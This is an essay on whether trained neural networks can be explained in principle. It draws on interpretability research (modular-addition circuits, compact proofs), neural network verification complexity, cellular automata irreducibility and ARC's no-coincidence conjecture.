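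Boge, another philosopher of science, thinks that the problems Creel identified in complex simulations all recur with AI, but that AI adds a new one. People write down the equations behind a weather simulation, so they know which assumptions about the air are built into it. With a trained network, they may not know what it has learned about its subject from the data. This distinction matters for AlphaFold because a biologist might want to know how the network works, or only what it has learned about proteins.

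Beisbart's entry, which appeared in October 2026, treats these as separate topics. On the first, AI as an object of knowledge, he asks what opacity and its opposites are, what causes opacity, why anyone should want to reduce it, how to reduce it, and how far we can expect to reduce it. On the second, he asks what AI contributes to people's knowledge and understanding of other things. These questions are unsettled, and Beisbart writes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an application gives a certain output for a given input. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five common properties of these networks and asks which are enough to produce each of two kinds of opacity.

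### A test for understanding

If explanations leave out most of the detail, we need a way to tell whether someone has understood one. The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed a test, first with Dennis Dieks in 2005 and then in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

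Anyone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see, without solving an equation, that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder. Someone who understands the counting network can likewise say what changing its −2 to −1 would do. But someone who knows a language model only from a printout of one forward pass can't say what a different prompt would do without running the model again.

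The result of De Regt's test depends on the scientists and their skills, so a theory can be intelligible to a specialist but not to a beginner. The scientists don't have to be human. Krenn and Champion wanted to apply the test to machines but found the condition about exact calculation an obstacle, presumably because computers work by calculating exactly. They therefore turned the test into one of whether whoever claims to understand something can teach it to someone else.

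### Who has to understand

Nobody understands every part of an airliner, but each part has an engineer who understands it, and the others rely on that engineer's word. If understanding a network worked like this, experts could understand it collectively even if no single expert could explain the whole. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* examines this arrangement in science. It depends on trust, and the usual view is that people can only trust someone who can be held to account, which a network can't be. If the network is also essentially opaque, as Koskinen holds, then engineers can vouch for its layout and its chips, but no specialist understands the trained weights well enough to vouch for them.

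Perhaps the best experts in a subject could learn what a network has learned, even if the engineers could not. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have and teach them to grandmasters.

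AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, z, along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and along lines that its search had rated as worse. They then looked for candidate concepts, each a list of numbers, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible. They required v·z (the entries of v multiplied by the matching entries of z, then added up) to be at least as large at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse ones. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

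The next two stages removed most of the candidates. The first stage tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on others. For the concepts they report, it improved much more than an identical copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second stage tested whether a concept was new. The researchers checked whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

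Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts each. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
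| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster chose to move White's bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to attack a knight, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back to the natural square. The detour matters several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. With the pawn on its original square, the sacrifice loses. This is a full explanation because it identifies the detail that matters and what would happen without it. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move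 clever because it provoked the pawn advance.

The totals are weaker evidence than they appear that the grandmasters learned particular concepts. Schut and colleagues trained the earlier version of AlphaZero on random positions as a control, but they report no such control for the people. They acknowledge that the second phase may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players of this standard do so anyway. They call the result a proof of concept. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters in the last phase often mentioned that move in their comments and then played something else.

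At most, the grandmasters learned about chess, not about the network. They could see why a move was good, but they knew no more than before about how the weights produced it. The eight concepts out of 13 also came from the fewer than 2% of candidates that had passed both filters, so they are weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn. The result does refute the view that people can't grasp anything a network has learned beyond human knowledge. But it depended on world champions, a game with exact rules and a program that could supply the right answer to every puzzle.

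### Physics that no physicist can follow

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, uses AI to design experiments. In 2017 his group worked out why a computer's design for entangling photons worked, and found a new method in it. Understanding a design like that usually took weeks. The group then read de Regt and built a program called Theseus, which represents an optical experiment as a graph and removes every unnecessary part. When Theseus solved a problem about entangling pairs of simple quantum systems, the physicists recognised at once why the solution worked and extended it to more complicated systems on their own, which meets de Regt's test for understanding.

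AI-generated designs for gravitational wave detectors were harder to understand. Hundreds of researchers have spent two or three decades designing these detectors, which are among the most sensitive instruments ever conceived. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used AI to search for better designs and found more than a dozen that should, in theory, be more sensitive. After half a year of analysis, they still couldn't see the main idea behind the designs. Krenn and Champion write that one can compute the designs by hand or with software, "but we failed to understand why they worked".

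This case from working scientists is a counterexample to the third step. Krenn and his colleagues are experts, they have the complete design, and they can calculate what it will do. The thing they can't explain is a measuring instrument, so the difficulty doesn't come from the weights of a neural network. Being able to derive the result hasn't given them an explanation, though they may still find one, as they did with the photons.

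Krenn expects such cases to become common. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an extract from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, in which Krenn calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. The mathematician Terence Tao makes a related complaint in an interview with The Atlantic, which Crooked Timber quotes. He says using AI tools is like "taking a helicopter to drop you off at the site", when reaching the site was only part of the value of solving the problem.

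Duede (2023), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that philosophers are more pessimistic than scientists about opaque AI because they overlook how scientists use it. On this view, the justification for a breakthrough comes from the whole process of discovery, and the network's output is only one part of that process. The detectors fit this account fairly well. Physicists can verify the designs with tools independent of the program that found them, so they have good grounds to believe that the designs would work. But this doesn't address Krenn's worry, which is about understanding the designs rather than knowing that they work.

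Krenn and Champion doubt that looking inside the machine is the best way to learn from it, since people don't learn from each other by examining neurons. They propose an AI teacher that would explain new ideas with diagrams and examples, answer questions and set exercises. Learning from AI may be harder in physics than it was in chess. Newsroom America reports that science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and that scientists would probably not be content with a skill they couldn't explain to their colleagues.

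An AI teacher could also give an explanation that sounds convincing and is wrong. With the detectors, at least, physicists could check the explanation by using it to predict how moving a mirror would change the sensitivity, and then doing the exact calculation.

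## What "in principle" allows, and what it costs

Step 4 of the argument is that people can, in principle, explain a network's behaviour. Even if "explain" means only "work out", the step depends on what "in principle" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, each more demanding than the one before. Questions about programs and board games show how they differ.

| What "in principle" can mean | A question that meets this standard but not the next |
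|---|---|
| The facts settle the answer | Which computer programs will eventually stop? Each one either will or won't, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure gives the right answer for all of them. |
| Some procedure would find the answer | Can White force a win at chess? Checking every possible game would settle it, but there are far too many games. |
| People can carry out the procedure | Who wins at draughts if neither player makes a mistake? In 2007, after 18 years of computing, researchers showed that it is a draw, but nobody can follow the whole search. |
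| A person can grasp why | Who wins at noughts and crosses if neither player makes a mistake? Nobody, and a child can learn why. |

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect for which the first meaning would be enough. It would know the position of everything in the universe and every force at one moment, and could calculate with all of it, so nothing would be uncertain to it. This intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, could predict the paths of three planets pulling on one another, for which people have no general formula, and it could also predict a chatbot's answers. But Laplace was writing about probability, which he argued people need because they will always be infinitely far from such an intellect.

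The determination premise supports only the first meaning. But when people hear that a network is understandable in principle, they usually assume the fourth meaning, that a patient engineer could come to understand why it answers as it does. Whether the second and third meanings apply depends on what we want to know about the network.

### The cost of one answer

A dense language model uses all of its weights for every token, with about one multiplication and one addition per weight. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token. A computer can do these in a fraction of a second, but a person doing one operation a second would need about 2,000 years. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take that person about two million years.

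People can recompute a single answer, and needing a computer to do it is no more of a problem than it is in weather forecasting. But people often want to know how a network will behave on every possible input. An engineer may ask whether a classifier will ever mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and a regulator may ask whether any prompt will make a chatbot explain how to make a poison.

The nine-number network had only four combinations of inputs to check, but each extra on-or-off input doubles the number of combinations. A standard test for image classifiers uses 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236. A computer that had checked a billion billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 of them.

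### Checking many inputs at once

One proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the two inputs to the counting network can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1. Let s be the sum of the inputs. If s is at most 1, then h2 is zero and the output is s, which is at most 1. If s is more than 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is less than 1.

This works because a unit that computes max(0, z) either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once we fix which units do which, the rest is linear arithmetic, which computers handle quickly. But each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with n units may have 2^n cases.

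*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program for proving facts about neural networks and tests it on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units that output max(0, z), which allows about 10^90 cases. The program temporarily lets units break the max(0, z) rule, repairs the violations one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. Many of the units turned out not to matter, so the search was much shorter than the worst case. The program proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised programs had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units.

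### A logic puzzle inside a network

Katz and colleagues also argued that no method is likely to be fast for every network, because the problem is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if anyone with the right evidence can quickly check a "yes" answer. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found one since computer scientists identified these problems in the 1970s, and most experts believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

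Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in Katz and colleagues' proof and repaired them. The main idea is that a network can contain a logic puzzle. For example, take four switches, A, B, C and D, and look for a setting that meets three conditions:

- A is on or B is on.
- A is off, B is on, or C is off.
- B is off, C is on, or D is on.

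A few units can check each condition. The counting network with its −2 changed to −1 checks the first one, since it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is on. Another unit adds up the three results, so the output is 3 exactly when the switches meet all three conditions. A fast way to tell whether such a network can ever output 3 would also be a fast way to solve these puzzles, which are NP-complete.

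One of the flaws involved inputs such as 0.4, which are neither on nor off. Sälzer and Lange excluded them by adding units that compute max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ for each input x and requiring the result to be zero, which happens only when x is 0 or 1.

They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so shallow networks don't avoid the difficulty. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the paper, adds that the problem is still hard when every unit computes max(0, z). It becomes easy if the number of these units has a fixed limit, but large networks have many of them.

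### The search for circuits

Explaining how a network works is a different task from proving what it will do, and it has its own search problems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for *circuits*, groups of connected parts that carry out a recognisable step of the computation. One way to test a proposed circuit is to delete the rest of the network and check whether the circuit still gives the network's answer.

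In the counting network, h1 alone passes this test on three of the four inputs and fails only on (1, 1). A researcher who never tried (1, 1) would wrongly conclude that h2 is unnecessary.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the counting network. Finding a circuit below a given size that works on one given input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to work on every input, the problem is in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Neither restricting the network's depth nor accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one removes the difficulty. The gap between working on one input and working on all of them may partly explain why circuits that pass researchers' tests often fail on new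 data.

Some less ambitious searches are easy. A researcher can delete units one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one forward pass per unit and gives a working circuit and one unit it needs, though the circuit may contain many useless units. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known program from 2023, which removes one component at a time, sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem. It is also easy to find the units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another.

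These theorems apply to the search for circuits of individual neurons in language models, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons. They don't cover whole transformers.

### Questions no procedure can settle

What people can work out about a transformer depends on whether the length of the text and the precision of the numbers are limited. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether any text would make a given encoder, a transformer that classifies text instead of writing it, answer "yes". They proved that if the text can be any length and the arithmetic is idealised, the question is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly for every encoder. It stays undecidable even if the number of bits is limited but can grow slowly with the length of the text.

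Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits and accept texts only up to a maximum length. Either limit makes the question decidable. With a maximum length, for instance, a computer could try every text. However, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible inputs of just 100 tokens. Sälzer and colleagues also proved that with a fixed number of bits, the problem is still so hard in the worst case that they call it practically intractable. So the amount of computation required, not undecidability, stops people from answering such questions about today's models.

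*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives an example of how tests can mislead. It describes a program, which a transformer can carry out, that accepts only texts listing every four-digit binary number in order, from 0000 to 1111, with a letter after each number. Rules also limit which letters can be next to each other. The shortest text the program accepts has 16 entries. With 40-digit numbers, the shortest would have about a trillion, though the transformer would not need to be much larger. Anyone who tested the transformer on ordinary texts would see it reject them all, and might conclude that it rejects everything.

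More elaborate constructions of this kind make the problem even harder. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that, on standard assumptions, deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all can take doubly exponential time. They studied a simplified transformer, but they say the results carry over to arithmetic with a fixed number of bits if the order of operations is also fixed. The same condition made the Feynman answers repeatable. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes a general lack of work on verifying transformers and mentions only two exceptions, both studies of whether small changes to the input alter the output.

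### Whether the worst case matters

A defender of the argument can reply that all these theorems are about the worst case. They rule out, or make unlikely, a method that is fast for every network, but there may be one that is fast for the networks people train. The collision avoidance networks are an example. Similarly, programs that solve logic puzzles routinely handle large practical problems even though the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues agree that hardness is no reason to give up, and point out that people can translate some circuit problems into logic puzzles and use those programs.

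The reply is correct about the theorems, but it needs evidence about trained networks, and there is little so far. A large language model has thousands of times as many hidden units as a drone network. Adolfi and colleagues allow that training might produce a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

Cryptography also shows that questions about a function can be hard to answer in almost every case, even when all of the function's details are public. SHA-256 is a *hash function* that turns any file into a string of 256 bits, and changing one letter of the file changes about half of them. The US government has published every step, and a laptop can hash a short file in microseconds. But nobody knows how to find a file that produces a given string except by trying files until one works, which would take about 2^256 (roughly 10^77) attempts.

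Engineers could build SHA-256, for files of a fixed length, out of the same kinds of units as the logic puzzle. They would have chosen every weight in this neural network themselves, but they still couldn't say which input gives a particular output. So knowing a network's weights and the rules of arithmetic is not enough to answer every question about it, even with all the computers in the world.

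Questions about trained networks are probably easier to answer than questions about SHA-256. Its designers made it give similar files unrelated outputs, while a dog classifier is only useful if it usually gives similar photographs similar answers. Cryptographers also understand SHA-256 quite well without being able to answer every question about it, because they know what its steps are for and why those steps make it hard to reverse. This undermines the common argument that unanswered questions prove people don't understand neural networks.

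### Having to run the whole thing

With a hash, the hard part is working backwards. Some processes are hard to predict because nobody can find the result much faster than by running them. Stephen Wolfram called this *computational irreducibility* in the 1980s and studied it with cellular automata.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule gives the next value for each one, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

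Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A block of 1s surrounded by 0s therefore loses one cell from each end at every step. A block of 1,001 cells disappears at step 501, and we can work this out without running the steps.

Rule 110 is almost as short. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both neighbours are 1. But with the right starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. We could therefore use a shortcut for predicting its long-run behaviour to work out which programs eventually stop, but Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

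Wolfram guessed from numerical experiments that most of the complicated-looking automata are irreducible. He also suggested that irreducible processes in nature are why complex systems are so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules they knew to have been proven irreducible.

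The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define emergence. In his terms, a property is *weakly emergent* if someone can derive it from the facts about a system's parts, but only by simulating the system. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) lists connectionist modelling, an older name for work with neural networks, among the sciences where weak emergence is common. *Varieties of Emergence* contrasts it with strong emergence, in which facts about the whole don't follow from facts about the parts even in principle. "In principle" has the first of the four meanings in that definition. The determination premise rules out strong emergence in a network's outputs, but weak emergence is enough to leave people without an explanation.

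Taken literally, Bedau's definition also seems to cover the output of a hash function, since the only known way to get it is to run the function. This seems wrong, because the output looks like random noise. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* proposes a stricter account in which the large-scale behaviour must also be compressible, meaning that it has a pattern someone could describe briefly.

### Simple laws for complicated automata

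Israeli and Goldenfeld argued in 2004 that only people who need every detail of an irreducible process would have to run it and watch. They looked for *coarse-grainings*, simpler descriptions that leave out most of the detail but still correctly predict what remains.

Israeli and Goldenfeld give rule 146 as one example. Its output looks random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. They divided the row into groups of three cells and recorded only whether all three cells in each group were 1. This record follows rule 128 exactly, with one step of rule 128 for every three steps of rule 146.

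This works because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can appear only where there were five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. Nine 1s in a row make up three full groups, so a group is full only if it and both its neighbours were full three steps before. This is rule 128. Anyone who wants to know only when a solid block of 1s will disappear can therefore ignore the random-looking cells around it, and can understand the answer as well as calculate it.

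Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 256 rules and found coarse-grainings for 240. They didn't know whether they had failed on the other 16 because of limited computing power or for a deeper reason.

This is good evidence that complicated behaviour can follow simple large-scale laws, but it is weaker evidence that processes known to be irreducible can. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so that pattern can occur only in the starting row. If we record only whether each group of five cells shows this pattern, the record is all zeros after the first step. This law is simple and correct, and it describes an irreducible process, but it gives almost no information about that process. When the researchers kept more information about rule 110, they could simplify it only modestly. With groups of 11 cells, they could eliminate fewer than a quarter of the 2,048 possible patterns.

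The two physicists are more optimistic in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They argue that the laws of automata tend to become very simple at large scales, and that the chance of finding a coarse-graining approaches certainty as the groups get larger.

Larger groups also make the search take much more computation. A group of three cells has eight patterns, and there are 2^8 = 256 ways to sort these into two kinds, so a computer can easily try them all. With groups of seven cells there are 2^128 ways, or about 10^38. Song and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched systematically up to groups of seven with a method similar to those used to solve logic puzzles. As with the drone networks, this was much faster than trying every case.

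Nobody has shown whether large language models are irreducible. Some broad features of their answers stay the same even when the details vary. The Feynman answers named his birthplace in different ways, but they all put it in the same city.

Coarse descriptions of what happens inside a network are harder to find. Williams and colleagues note that neurons and weights often don't correspond to meaningful functions, so researchers increasingly look for parts that are more abstract or spread over many neurons. With three cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could test every way of discarding detail. Nobody can do this for a network with a million units, so researchers have to guess which facts about its activity to keep, then test whether those facts predict what the network does.

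## Whether a network must have a short explanation

Failing to find a simpler description of a large network doesn't prove that none exists. Small networks give better evidence, because researchers can examine every part of them. A few lines of mathematics explain most of what one network with hundreds of thousands of weights does, but nobody has fully explained another network with 432 weights.

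### Adding on a clock face

The best-known success is a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Clocks do the same with 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task. It reads two numbers from 0 to 112, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. The researchers found in its weights a method that nobody had programmed.

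The method uses waves. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and put the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where 2π is a full turn. The network then does the following:

1. It replaces a and b with the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, 2πk(a + b)/113. This takes multiplication, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
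3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).
4. It does this for five frequencies and adds up the scores.

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only if 113 divides k(a + b − c). Since 113 is prime and doesn't divide k, it must divide a + b − c, so c is the right answer.

If we use 5 instead of 113, we can do the calculation by hand. For example, 3 + 4 is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

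| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score for k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but it also gives two wrong answers a positive score. Together, the two frequencies give every wrong answer a score of −0.5.

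This matters much more with 113, where the points on the circle are close together. One of the five frequencies in the trained network was 14. Since 14 × 8 = 112, an answer off by 8 lands almost a whole number of turns away and scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. A tiny error elsewhere in the network could reverse that order. The other four frequencies were 35, 41, 42 and 52, and they don't favour the same wrong answer. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the one off by 8 gets about 1.4.

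### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways, beginning with the weights that convert the activity of the hidden units into scores. If the account is right, these weights should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The ten patterns reproduced the weights with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their total size.

Next, they compared the formula with the network's outputs. The network produces 113 scores for each of the 113 × 113 pairs of inputs, or about 1.4 million scores in all. The formula, which has five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in them. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's cut the loss to about a fifth of what it had been, so the part that the formula left out was making the network's predictions worse overall.

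They also removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Finally, they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, and the network stayed just as accurate.

This is an explanation in the full sense because someone who understands it can predict what would happen if a frequency were missing, without running the network. It fits on a page, although the network has more than 200,000 weights. It leaves out some detail, since 79 hidden units did not fit the simple formulas well. Finding it took a lot of manual effort, on a task whose mathematics people already understood thoroughly. But it refutes the view that nobody can ever understand a trained network.

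### Two methods for the same sum

Training on the same task can also produce a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add with 59 in place of 113. In some, they switched off *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each token counts, so that every token counted equally. Both kinds of network put the numbers on circles and gave correct answers. The standard network they examined used the method above, which they call the Clock. The one without attention could not easily multiply, and it used a method nobody had described before, which they call the Pizza.

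The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, for example, 12 and 2 add up to 2, and so do 11 and 3, 9 and 5, and 8 and 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 1 o'clock and those of the last two towards 7 o'clock, so all four are on the line from 1 to 7. Pairs with a different total have their midpoints on a different line, so the network can get the total from the line. The lines cut the circle into slices, which gives the method its name.

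The method fails for 10 and 4 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is on every line. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the Clock network got every answer right.

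This weakness also shows up in the formula. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which is close to zero when a and b are almost opposite. With one circle isolated, this formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Someone who knew only the Clock method might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit and given the wrong explanation.

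Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither method in its standard form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left to analyze in detail later. So the network that adds modulo 113 has been explained successfully, but it is probably not typical, even among networks that do addition.

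The universality hypothesis, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe it in *Unboxing the Black Box*, is that similar features and circuits may recur across tasks and models. If so, people could apply explanations of toy networks to the largest ones. The results on modular addition count against a simple version of this hypothesis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract method behind the variants, and notes how much they differ in detail. Plain layered networks used every distinct frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

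### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Replacing parts of a network with formulas tests an explanation on average, so it can miss rare failures. A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, these networks were right 99.92% of the time.

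Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. That proof needs no understanding, but it is long, and for a bigger network it would be too long to carry out. Someone who knows how the network works can skip most of the cases. The idea is to measure understanding by how short a proof can be while still guaranteeing high accuracy.

The networks simply attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. This is just enough for the hardest lists, such as 40, 39, 39 and 39, where one copy of the larger number must get more attention than three copies of the smaller number combined.

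A proof based on an explanation of a network has to assume the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out, so an explanation that omits something important gives a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, and three of them show this pattern.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
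| The separate paths through the network, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because attention takes an average over the numbers in the list. If the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that mix them, so the proof has to check far fewer lists.

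Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and they gave weaker guarantees because that understanding was imperfect. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better when the network's attention followed the size of the numbers more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

Noise in the weights hindered the attempt to make the proofs even shorter. The network computes the attention from one number to another by multiplying several tables of weights. Each table is a simple pattern plus a small remainder with no visible structure. A proof that uses only the simple patterns has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way, so the total error it must allow for is orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee becomes worthless.

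As a simpler example, suppose that a hundred numbers are each either 0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1, but if the signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.1 in size. Adding them all up would give the actual total, but the proof was meant to avoid that long calculation.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short reason, at least none a person could read, why the noise in a network stays small from layer to layer. If they are right, a network can have a short explanation of what it does but no short proof that nothing else in it interferes. A reductionist could fairly say that the proof is also part of understanding the network. The explanation is enough for many purposes, but an engineer who has to rule out rare failures also needs the proof.

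### Whether every surprising fact has a reason

One way around this problem is to treat the leftover parts as ordinary noise instead of assuming the worst about them. This is safe only if they contain no hidden pattern that matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, has proposed a conjecture that would support this approach.

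ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. But if 3 turned out to make up 11%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

To turn this into something that could be true or false, ARC uses circuits made of logic gates that are reversible, meaning that each gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Take a reversible circuit C with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

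- for every C that has the property P, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V output 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size. The advice plays the part of the reason, and V checks it.

The property is an outrageous coincidence because so many inputs could break it. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such cases, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have none, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. Anyone can check this explanation quickly by looking at the gates.

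ARC rejected a simpler version about circuits that output 1 on every input, because V could test a few random inputs without needing a reason for the circuit's behavior.

The conjecture would support the optimist's argument because a trained network is a similar coincidence: its weights give a low loss, while almost all other settings give a high one. ARC believes that the structure of the network must explain this low loss, but says it might lose confidence in that belief if the conjecture proved false. If ARC is right, a checkable explanation exists even where nobody has found it, and the fourth step of the argument rests on more than hope.

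How much this helps depends on the length of the reason. The conjecture allows advice that is longer than the description of the circuit. ARC thinks advice growing only slightly faster than the circuit would probably be enough, but even that could be about as long as the weights, and nobody could read advice that long for a model with a hundred billion weights. ARC accepts this. It wants explanations that a computer can use, for instance to estimate how often a network will fail in ways too rare to show up in tests, and it writes that it does not seek explanations that people can understand.

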